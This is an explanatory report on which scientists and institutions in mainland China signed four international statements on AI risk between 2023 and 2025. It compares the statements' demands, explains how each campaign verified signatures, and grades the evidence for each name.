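# Chinese signatories of international statements on AI extinction risk, a pause, red lines and superintelligence

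## What do the four statements ask for, and what does signing one involve?

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published open statements about the dangers of advanced AI and collected signatures from scientists, executives, politicians and the public. Four of these reached a worldwide audience: a March 2023 letter asking for a pause in training the largest AI systems, a single sentence of May 2023 on the risk of human extinction, a September 2025 call for international "red lines", and an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Some of China's best-known AI scientists are among the signatories. How much we can infer from their signatures depends on the wording, since the four requests differ a good deal, and on how carefully the organisers checked who was signing.

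### The four texts

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. Perrigo (2023) covered it for TIME on 29 March in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*.

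The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The pause would be public and verifiable and cover all the key developers, while ordinary AI development continued. If the labs cannot arrange it quickly, the letter calls on governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also calls for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research, among other measures.

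The letter does not specify how to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQs, the institute suggested a threshold on the amount of training computation and described the affected labs as a very small group. It responded to the worry that other countries would use the pause to catch up by saying that six months was too short.

One of the letter's rhetorical questions is whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In writing on AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Both 2025 campaigns raise the same concern.

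The extinction statement is far shorter. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023, and its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the full text. The signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", on a level with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies. The statement sets no date and does not require anyone in particular to act. The organisers explain in the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* that they kept it short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would show how many of them shared it. Brevity also makes it easier to recruit signatories, because each further claim gives somebody a reason not to sign, as a commenter pointed out in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

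The red lines call came more than two years later. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the non-profit The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI) organised it, and the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a United Nations meeting in New York on 22 September 2025 (CeSIA, The Future Society and CHAI, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). Unlike the extinction statement, it is addressed to governments and sets a deadline. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and to have it operating by then with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

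The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025) defines a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers' examples would forbid using AI for nuclear launch decisions, social scoring or mass surveillance. They would also forbid systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately switch off if they lose control of them. But the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. A professor in Beijing who signed has therefore asked for an agreement on red lines, but has not taken a position on mass surveillance.

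A month later, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In one sentence, the signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition, how to measure consensus or buy-in, or who would decide that these conditions had been met.

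Even people who signed the superintelligence statement describe it differently. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell, who called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and presented it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, calls it a ban. The statement's text supports the newsletter's description, because a prohibition that ends when certain conditions hold is still a prohibition until then, though Russell is right that it would not be permanent by design.

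The institute's own web pages give different launch dates. There is no good reason to doubt 22 October 2025, which appears in both its newsletter and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), a news report from that evening. The institute's index of open letters has 22 September 2025, the day the red lines call appeared, and its launch announcement now carries the date 27 March 2026.

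### From a priority to a prohibition

The four requests range roughly from mild to strong. The extinction statement is the mildest, since it ranks a danger without proposing a remedy. The red lines call goes further and asks governments for enforceable limits by a fixed date, though it doesn't settle what the limits are. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement both ask for some AI development to stop, and it is hard to say which is the stronger request. The pause would have restricted a few labs immediately, but only for about six months. The superintelligence prohibition would leave existing systems alone and apply to a kind of AI that nobody had built, but it could last for decades if its conditions were never met.

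A person can therefore sign one statement and decline another without inconsistency, so a scientist's signature on one is poor evidence of what he or she thinks about the other three. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined the pause letter but signed the extinction statement in 2023. He had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The extinction statement, which he signed two months later, did not commit his company to any specific action. Someone who finds talk of extinction far-fetched could still want the pause, because the pause letter covers propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control. A supporter of red lines may want AI kept away from nuclear weapons while hoping that research towards superintelligence continues.

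None of the four statements is binding, even on its signatories. Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause, as Semafor noted when the Future of Life Institute tried again in 2025. The red lines call set a deadline of the end of this month, December 2026. By the middle of the year, its organisers could point to six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but not to an agreement between governments. In September, after world leaders at the United Nations had called for the race to superintelligence to be reined in, the Future of Life Institute's director welcomed the calls and asked for "practical solutions" (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

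### How a name gets onto a list

Each of the four statements has had an online form for people who wanted to sign, and organisers have also asked some people directly. The process between submitting the form and appearing on the published list varies.

The red lines call is the most selective. Its organisers invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", review every submission before publishing it, and send a confirmation email, a process that can take two days. Institutions can sign in their own name, which matters for China. The Center for AI Safety verified the signatories of the extinction statement by email or personal contact, and sorted them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". New names appeared slowly, which annoyed some early supporters. One complained on LessWrong that people he had persuaded to sign were missing, and a volunteer replied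 that a team had been checking names since the launch.

The Future of Life Institute let anyone sign its letter. It now checks each signature by email and filters out spam and duplicates, and a staff member reviews it. Some signatures are also marked "verified", which the institute says means that its staff have been in direct contact with the person or that the person has announced the signature publicly. For a Chinese scientist with a common name, this mark is much stronger evidence of who signed than an email address.

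The institute adopted these checks after people shared the pause letter on social media in March 2023, while it was still under embargo, and pranksters filled in the form under other people's names. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists three of the people they impersonated: Altman; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and China's president, Xi Jinping.

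The report about Xi is correct. Readers saw the entry at the time, and one copied it into *FLI open letter*, another LessWrong discussion, including a list of foreign decorations and the spelling "Poeple's Republic of China". Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* relays the same story from The Guardian, which blamed weak identity checks before the release. Nobody seems to have believed the entry was real. The institute has acknowledged in general terms that people added names "incorrectly and maliciously", and Anthony Aguirre, then its vice-president, confirmed two specific cases to Gorrell, a journalist at Pirate Wires, those of Altman and Bill Gates.

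Aguirre added that the institute had removed both names and tightened its vetting. Gorrell found that Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule appeared near the top of the list. The institute then stopped displaying new signatures while it worked through the backlog, and posted a notice that it had verified the names near the top "independently and directly". In its FAQs of 31 March, it repeats this assurance, again only for the top of the list. A prominent Chinese name near the top is therefore safe to use, but an obscure one further down needs confirmation from another source, ideally the person named.

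A genuine signature can also mean less than full agreement. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed the pause letter and then wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement and later explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction". One LessWrong commenter called this "something like a retraction". The Future of Life Institute accepts that some signatories disagree with parts of its letter. A scientist's own words, before or after signing, are therefore often better evidence of their views than the signature.

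### How many people signed

Signature counts for the pause letter can be misleading. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) gives "more than 1,800 signatures" as of 31 March 2023. On the same day, the institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, more than 3,300 people from those two groups alone, and VICE's article gives a total above 30,000. The most likely explanation is that Reuters counted the names on display and the institute counted every signature it had received.

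| Statement | Early count | Latest count | Source of latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | over 1,800 on display (31 March 2023) | 31,810 (3 August 2026) | Future of Life Institute |
| Extinction statement | about 350 (launch, May 2023) | no running total | Center for AI Safety |
| Red lines call | over 200 people and 70 organisations (22 September 2025) | over 300 people and over 90 organisations (30 July 2026) | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
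| Superintelligence statement | almost 65,000 (end of October 2025) | 71,390 (26 July 2026) or 134,015 (3 August 2026) | Future of Life Institute |

The figure of 350 for the extinction statement comes from a LessWrong commenter and is approximate.

The two totals for the superintelligence statement are harder to reconcile. The lower one, from the statement's own site, includes 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition. The higher one is in the index of open letters on the institute's main site. The institute doesn't explain the difference on either page. The two readings were taken eight days apart, far too short a time for 62,000 new signatures. The index also showed exactly 134,015 on 17 June, so its count had not changed in almost seven weeks. The statement's site may also have been showing an old count, since its total implies only about 6,400 new signatures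 in the nine months after October 2025, compared with ten times as many in the first ten days. "More than 71,000" is the most that both pages support. On either count, the great majority of signatories are members of the public, whose signatures are not evidence of scientific opinion.

### Who counts as a Chinese signatory

In this report, a Chinese signatory is a scientist or scholar who works at an institution in mainland China. Chinese nationality or a Chinese name is not enough. On the extinction statement, for example, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing count, but Dawn Song, who teaches at Berkeley, does not. Song and other members of the diaspora are left out because the question is what people say from inside the Chinese system, with Chinese employers and readers. Signatories in Hong Kong are labelled as such, and those in Taiwan, such as its former digital minister Audrey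 Tang, are excluded.

It can be hard to tell where company researchers are based. A research scientist at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, signed the extinction statement, but the firm has offices in several countries and the list does not give a city.

A missing name is harder to interpret than a signature, because the organisers approached some people and left others to find the form. Someone who did not sign may have refused, hesitated or never been contacted. A person has publicly refused only if they are on record saying that they would not sign or that they reject what the text asks for.

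## Which Chinese scientists signed the two statements of 2023?

According to published lists and interviews, nine scientists at mainland Chinese institutions signed the pause letter, the extinction statement or both. One secondary account adds a tenth, Huang Tiejun, who headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Only two of the ten, Zeng Yi and Cai Hengjin, appear to have signed both. The evidence is stronger for some names than for others, and for three of them it is only an entry on a list that anyone could ask to join.

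For that reason, each name below has one of three labels. "Confirmed by the person" means the scientist has talked about signing, for example in an interview given as a signatory. "Official list" means the name is on the organisers' list or a copy of it. "Reported by others" means a journalist or analyst calls the person a signatory, but no list or statement by the person has confirmed it so far. An official listing is stronger evidence for the extinction statement than for the pause letter, because the Center for AI Safety checked its names from the start.

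### The pause letter

The institute's full list has tens of thousands of names and is not in alphabetical order. A blog copied the beginning of it in the first days. This copy, Careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), has 837 entries, less than half of the roughly 1,800 names on display at the end of March. Several people appear twice, and one signatory's biography is identical to that of Timothy Wirth, a former US senator listed more than 300 places higher. It is still the best guide to which scientists in China signed early.

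Zeng Yi is the most prominent Chinese signatory. He directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation. He has unusual official standing for someone who signs foreign open letters. The biography in his *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) lists him as a member of China's national governance committee for new-generation AI and of UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, also signed the pause letter.

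The evidence for Zeng's signature comes from Wenhui Bao, a Shanghai daily. On 12 May 2023 its reporter Shen Qiusha named him as a signatory and interviewed him about it. According to its headline, the interview, *对话曾毅* (2023) ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), explains why he signed. When Shen asked why he thought a six-month pause was necessary, Zeng defended the pause and did not correct the premise. This counts as confirmation from Zeng himself, in a mainland newspaper where he could have played the matter down.

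It is less clear when he signed. In late April two research centres that Zeng directs published a survey of Chinese opinion on the letter, *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), with Zeng as first author. It says that "some Chinese professionals" had signed but not that he was one of them. He may have signed after the survey was written but before the interview, or he may have preferred to keep his own position out of the survey.

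Huang Tiejun is a professor of computer science at Peking University and was president of BAAI, a state-backed research institute founded in 2018. The website of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, now lists him as BAAI's chairman. BAAI was among the first organisations in China to build large language models, with a system called Wudao. People in the field have compared BAAI to the Whampoa Academy, the military school that trained a generation of Chinese commanders, because so many of its researchers went on to important posts elsewhere.

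The claim that Huang signed the letter comes from Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article based mostly on Chinese-language sources. The article states it as fact and adds that Huang was still talking about the letter in mid-2025, when he credited it with delaying GPT-5. He may well have signed if he says this, but he could also have said it as an onlooker. Huang's name is not among the 837 early entries, but this proves very little, because Zeng's name is missing too and Zeng did sign. Huang was already interested in the subject in 2021, when he co-authored a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities. He therefore probably signed, but his signature remains "reported by others" until somebody produces his entry on the list or a statement from him that he signed.

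Whether Huang signed is worth settling, because he would be the only known signatory in China who ran an institute that was building large language models. The others study AI, use it or work in a different field.

The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* has the most direct testimony about the less famous names. The Hong Kong newspaper interviewed signatories on the mainland and in Hong Kong in the first days of April 2023. Its "AI experts" are a mixed group:

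- Cai Hengjin is a professor at Wuhan University, where he works at the university's institute for AI research, according to Das (2023), in *Halting AI*, an article for the Indian news site Firstpost that retells the Hong Kong report. He was the most alarmed of those interviewed, and thought that people had only "a couple of years" before AI outgrew them.
- A signatory named Zhang said "I signed" and explained that he wanted better coordination between the big companies that develop language models. He added that he did not agree with everything in the letter. He is almost certainly Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology and the only Zhang among the early entries.
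- Alfonso Ngan holds a chair in materials science at the University of Hong Kong and was its associate dean of engineering for research.
- Zhao Yaxiong and Chen Yongli run start-ups. Zhao's is called Tricorder Observability, and Chen's, Edgenesis, works on connecting everyday devices to the internet.

All five are also in the Careersettler copy, so each has both an entry and an interview. Zhao and Chen are company founders, so they are not counted as scientists, and Ngan belongs with the Hong Kong signatories.

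Ngan's interview shows that a signatory's concerns may have little to do with what a letter proposes. He told the newspaper about his university's decision to bar students from using ChatGPT for a semester while it worked out a policy on coursework. The letter would not have helped him with that, because a pause on training new models does not affect "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market", as the Future of Life Institute noted in its FAQs, and ChatGPT was already on the market. Zhao also described a use of existing systems, calling it a dangerous sign that people were having ChatGPT grade research papers. Both men wanted time to adjust and used the letter to say so.

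Three more entries in the copy belong to scientists at mainland institutions, and the list is the only evidence for them. They are Jia Xiaoxuan, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Liu Hao, a researcher at Zhejiang Lab, a government-backed institute in Hangzhou; and Ilya Vinnikov, who heads a molecular neurobiology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Vinnikov is included because he works in Shanghai. Liu's entry is the weakest of the three, because Liu Hao is a very common name and nothing in the entry distinguishes him from others who share it. All three entries are hundreds of places below the top names, which the institute said it had verified directly.

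Another early signatory, Zhu Xiaohu, founded the Center for Safe AGI, and his entry mentions membership of the CCF, usually short for the China Computer Federation. He probably belongs with the Chinese signatories, but his entry lists no city or university, and he is not in the count of nine. Several company founders with Chinese names are similarly hard to classify.

### The extinction statement

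The extinction statement is easier to check because its list of signatories is much shorter. When it was released, TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi.

Zhang Ya-Qin is the most senior figure in Chinese industry and academia to have signed either statement of 2023, and few people are better connected in Chinese AI. A former president of the search company Baidu, he was by then dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which works closely with companies. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) describes him as the institute's founding dean, a chair professor at the university and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The academy uses "foreign member" for people with another citizenship, but this report still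 counts him among the Chinese signatories.

Zhan Xianyuan is much more junior. He was an assistant professor at Tsinghua when he signed, and he works at Zhang's institute on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Two of the three Chinese signatories at the launch came from the same institute, and one of them was its dean. The three signatures are thus weaker evidence that the view was widely shared than if the three scientists had signed independently.

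TechNode's figure was correct at the time. An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May 2023, the day after the launch, displays the same three mainland scientists and no others. The organisers later added more people. The Center's current page opens with 50 names, including four mainland scientists: the original three and Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. The institute is a small college under the Communist Party's central administration that trains information security specialists.

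At least five Chinese scientists signed the statement on extinction risk. A longer copy of the list, from October 2024, includes Cai Hengjin of Wuhan far down, who had also signed the pause letter in March 2023. According to his entry, he was deputy director of a committee on "mental computation" in the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a national scholarly society. Although he is a professor of computer science, the organisers listed him under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists", which may be why counts of Chinese scientists tend to omit him.

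Alvin Wang Graylin is in the same category and does not count as a Chinese scientist. He was the China president of HTC, a Taiwanese maker of phones and virtual-reality headsets. Unlike Cai, he signed as a business executive and had no research post at a mainland institution. He is easy to include by mistake because he appears prominently on the current page, directly before Zhang Jianyi. He too was missing from the list on 31 May, so TechNode did not have to decide whether to count him.

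A few other signatories are borderline cases. Brian Tse, who was on the list from the start, runs Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. He is a signatory from inside China but not a scientist in the sense used here. Two company researchers appear on the longer list without a location: Zhang Hongyi of ByteDance and Qin Hongwei, a research director at SenseTime, a Chinese firm best known for facial recognition. Three signatories in Hong Kong are not AI developers. The philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen had signed by 31 May, and Bryan Druzin, who teaches law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is on the later copy.

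On 31 May Zhang Ya-Qin was seventh on the list of signatories, Zeng twelfth and Zhan thirteenth. Zhan, an assistant professor, was well ahead of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, so the order cannot reflect seniority alone. The most plausible explanation is that the Center wanted readers to notice that the concern was not confined to the West. Its press release also highlights "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signatories. From the mainland, these were two professors at one university, since Zeng works at a research institute.

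The most conspicuous missing name is Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and was dean of Tsinghua's institute for interdisciplinary information sciences. He is not on the archived list of May 2023 or among the several hundred names in the longer copy of October 2024. The Center's website loads its list in stages, so his name could in principle be further down, but this is very unlikely. The organisers put a Tsinghua assistant professor thirteenth, and their press release highlighted three Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman. They would hardly have put a Chinese winner of the same prize near the bottom.

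Yao therefore probably did not sign the extinction statement, though this does not mean he refused. The Center's material does not show whether anyone asked him. Indifference is an unlikely reason, because less than five months later he co-convened a meeting on AI safety in England and signed its joint statement, as Tsinghua AIR reported. He is also missing from the early entries of the pause letter, but this is weaker evidence that he did not sign, because many names were added later.

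### The two lists compared

The table lists the scientists together. A dash means only that there is no evidence of a signature. The pause letter's list of signatories is very long, so a name marked with a dash may still be on it.

| Scientist | Institution in 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | confirmed by the person | official list |
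| Cai Hengjin | Wuhan University | confirmed by the person | official list |
| Huang Tiejun | BAAI and Peking University | reported by others | – |
| Zhang Yizhe | Nanjing University of Science and Technology | confirmed by the person | – |
| Jia Xiaoxuan | Tsinghua University | official list | – |
| Liu Hao | Zhejiang Lab | official list | – |
| Ilya Vinnikov | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | official list | – |
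| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University | – | official list |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Tsinghua University | – | official list |
| Zhang Jianyi | Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | – | official list |
| Alfonso Ngan | University of Hong Kong | confirmed by the person | – |

The small overlap is unsurprising because the two requests were so different. Zhang Ya-Qin's case resembles Sam Altman's. His institute exists to work with industry, and signing a call for laboratories to stop training their largest models would have put him at odds with the companies around him. The extinction statement contained no demands on those companies. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits his position and would also apply to Zhan.

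Zhang Yizhe told the South China Morning Post that he was concerned about coordination between companies and about people losing their jobs to more productive models. A scientist worried mainly about jobs has no particular reason to sign a statement about extinction. Cai had reason to sign both statements, and did so, because he feared that AI might outgrow human control within a few years.

Huang is harder to explain. If he signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, the head of an institute that builds models endorsed the request that would have restricted developers and not the statement that required nothing of them. One possible explanation is that the pause would have had little effect on BAAI, because Chinese developers were still trying to catch up with GPT-4. Another is that nobody approached him in May. The pause letter was in the news worldwide for weeks, while the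 extinction statement was published with its first few hundred signatures already collected, so the organisers' contacts mattered more to who signed it.

In April 2023, Das gave a more hostile version of the idea that China would have lost little from a pause, arguing that the Chinese signatories shared an "ulterior motive" with Elon Musk, who had signed while building up his own AI team. American export controls kept Chinese firms from the best chips, Baidu had just called off a public demonstration of its chatbot, and a halt at GPT-4 would have given everybody behind OpenAI time to catch up. This is a reasonable description of Chinese companies' interests at the time, but there is little to suggest that it explains why these particular people signed. Das offers no evidence about any of them, and most were university researchers who had no competing model to protect. The argument also doesn't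 explain why Zeng and Cai signed the extinction statement, which would not have slowed OpenAI.

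## Which Chinese scientists and institutions signed the two calls of 2025?

At least eight scientists and scholars at mainland Chinese institutions signed the red lines call of September 2025. Four Chinese organisations also signed it, including Z.ai, a company that builds large language models. The superintelligence statement came a month later and has fewer known Chinese signatories: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai. It is unclear whether Zeng Yi signed it.

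### The scientists on the red lines call

The front page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has portraits of about sixty signatories, including former presidents and Nobel laureates. Four of those pictured work in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue Lan.

Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, which he received in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. He taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. He is now dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of Artificial Intelligence, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). He had signed the red lines call by its launch on 22 September, when CeSIA, The Future Society and CHAI named him in their press release. He probably signed neither statement of 2023, so the red lines call is the first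 of the four that he is known to have signed.

Xue Lan is a public policy scholar, not a computer scientist. He is dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international master's programme, and directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He studies how governments handle new technologies, and the red lines call is a request to governments. His signature is much stronger evidence about whether an international agreement is worth attempting than about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system.

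Zeng certainly signed, since he supplied a sentence of his own for the front page. He asks for "unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI", borrowing a phrase from the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. He is the only person from China among the eight signatories quoted on that page.

Four more mainland scholars are on the campaign's longer list, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*:

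- Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, is the second name on the page. He is also a professor at Tsinghua and the company's chief scientist, according to the website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.
- Huang Tiejun signed as chairman of BAAI. The claim that he signed the pause letter depends on one secondary account, so this is the first firm evidence of his signature on any of the four statements.
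- Zhan Xianyuan, who signed the extinction statement as an assistant professor at Tsinghua, is now an associate professor there.
- Liang Zheng is vice dean of the AI governance institute that Xue directs.

All four are listed under "Initial Signatories", as is Brian Tse of Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, which suggests that they joined by the launch or very soon after it. Bryan Druzin, the Hong Kong law professor who had signed the extinction statement, is further down among the general signatories. The list also includes Yuyin Liu of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association but gives no city, so Liu is not in the count of eight.

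All eight work in Beijing, six of them at Tsinghua. Four have roles in Xue's governance institute: Xue and Liang run it, Yao chairs its academic committee and Zhang Ya-Qin is a member of that committee. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), a notice about an article on extreme AI risks in the journal Science, lists both committee posts. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue were among the article's 25 authors, so all three had publicly warned of such risks more than a year before the red lines call.

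Three of the eight also work together outside the university. Xue, Zeng and Yao help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traced CnAISDA's origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s, and described its founding as the result of years of work by "policy entrepreneurs".

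An organiser who knew two or three of these people could therefore have reached most of the others, so the eight signatures are weak evidence of how widely Chinese scientists share the view. They are better evidence about the people Chinese institutions choose to represent them on AI safety, since several of the eight hold such roles.

### The four organisations

The organisations are BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. The last is easy to confuse with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a better-known centre that develops large models and is not on the list.

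The organisers don't publish joining dates, but the order of the names may indicate when each organisation signed. Only the first 63 organisations, which include BAAI and Beijing-AISI, are in roughly alphabetical order. Z.ai is 65th and the Shanghai institute is 73rd. The launch press release gave the total as 70. If the organisers added the later names as they arrived, BAAI and Beijing-AISI signed well before the launch, Z.ai signed shortly before it, and the Shanghai institute signed soon afterwards. The dates for the last two are uncertain, because 70 may be a rounded figure and they are only eight places apart. Tang was among the initial signatories, which makes an early date for Z.ai more likely.

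Three of the four organisations have a leader who also signed individually: Huang chairs BAAI, Zeng heads Beijing-AISI and Tang founded Z.ai. Adding the organisations to the individuals would count much of the same support twice. Only the Shanghai institute adds people from outside the Beijing group.

An institution's signature still adds something to those of individuals, because the head of a state-backed institute such as BAAI who signs in its name has to answer for it to colleagues and to the authorities that fund the institute, whereas a professor can sign as a private citizen. The signature does not mean that the Chinese government approved the text, and nothing in the campaign's material suggests that it did.

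Signing was also politically awkward for the four Chinese organisations. Taiwan AI Labs is on the same list, and the launch release calls Audrey Tang "Taiwan's first Digital Minister", a kind of title that mainland institutions usually avoid endorsing. But all four were still on the list in July 2026.

### Why Z.ai's signature is unusual

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of research at Tsinghua, makes the GLM family of language models and has since listed its shares in Hong Kong. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) describes it as the world's first listed company whose core business is general-purpose foundation models, which developers use to build other AI products. An international agreement on red lines would apply directly to its main product.

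eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* says that AI firms do not typically support third-party oversight and that OpenAI, Meta and Google have all resisted government measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement but not the red lines call. eWeek attributes their absence to the call's demand for binding rules.

Several senior people at the American companies signed it as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton. Their employers did not sign. Z.ai is the only leading commercial developer of large language models among the signatory organisations.

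Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, had already made a weaker promise at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where it was the only Chinese company to sign (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The companies there undertook to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do and organise themselves to keep them safe. Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and no outside body enforces them, whereas the red lines call asks for common limits enforced by governments. Chinese firms later adopted commitments similar to the Seoul ones at home.

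Signing put little burden on Z.ai at the time, because the call leaves the red lines to later negotiation and Z.ai could still object to any particular one. A company can also accept a rule that binds every developer more easily than it can hold back alone, particularly if its rivals are ahead. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other Chinese developers with much the same commercial interests, are not on the list, so those interests cannot be the whole explanation. Z.ai also kept its name on the list after it went public, though its new shareholders might have preferred fewer restrictions on its business.

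### The superintelligence statement

Chinese signatories of the superintelligence statement are harder to identify. The front page of its website shows the text and a running count of signatures but no names, and Hardin's launch announcement highlights no one from China. In 2023, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety advertised the Chinese professors who signed its statement. One likely reason for the difference is that the Future of Life Institute was addressing Americans. It released a poll of American opinion alongside the statement, and the signatories it highlighted included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

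The evidence for Yao is the strongest. The Future of Life Institute named him alongside Bengio, Russell and Hinton in its newsletter at the end of October 2025. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a Korean report on the launch, names both Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The only evidence for Zhang Ya-Qin is press coverage, but it describes a list that the organisers had just released, and others would easily have noticed a mistake about a former president of Baidu. He had also signed the extinction statement and the red lines call. It is therefore reasonable to count him as a signatory.

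Zhang Peng appears in the newsletter too, as one of two examples of AI company executives who had signed. The other, Emad Mostaque, had left Stability AI the year before. The institute identifies Zhang Peng more precisely in a comparison of eight AI developers, Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025):

| Company | Signatures the institute found |
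|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 current staff, none from the corporate leadership |
| Google DeepMind | 5 current staff, none from the corporate leadership |
| OpenAI | 4 current staff, none from the corporate leadership |
| Z.ai | the chief executive, Zhang Peng |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI | none |

Zhang Peng is thus the only chief executive among the eight to have signed. The comparison does not quite match the newsletter, which includes Meta researchers among the signatories. The newsletter may have counted former employees, whom the comparison leaves out. Z.ai itself is on the list of signatories of the red lines call, but neither source lists the company as a signatory of the superintelligence statement.

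Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence although his industry is racing to build it. An interview he gave three weeks earlier makes this less surprising. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025) reports his view that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. He also considered the concept too vague to date precisely. The statement covers only AI that surpasses people across the board, so by his own forecast it would not stop anything Z.ai was likely to build by 2030, and he could sign it in good faith without changing the company's plans.

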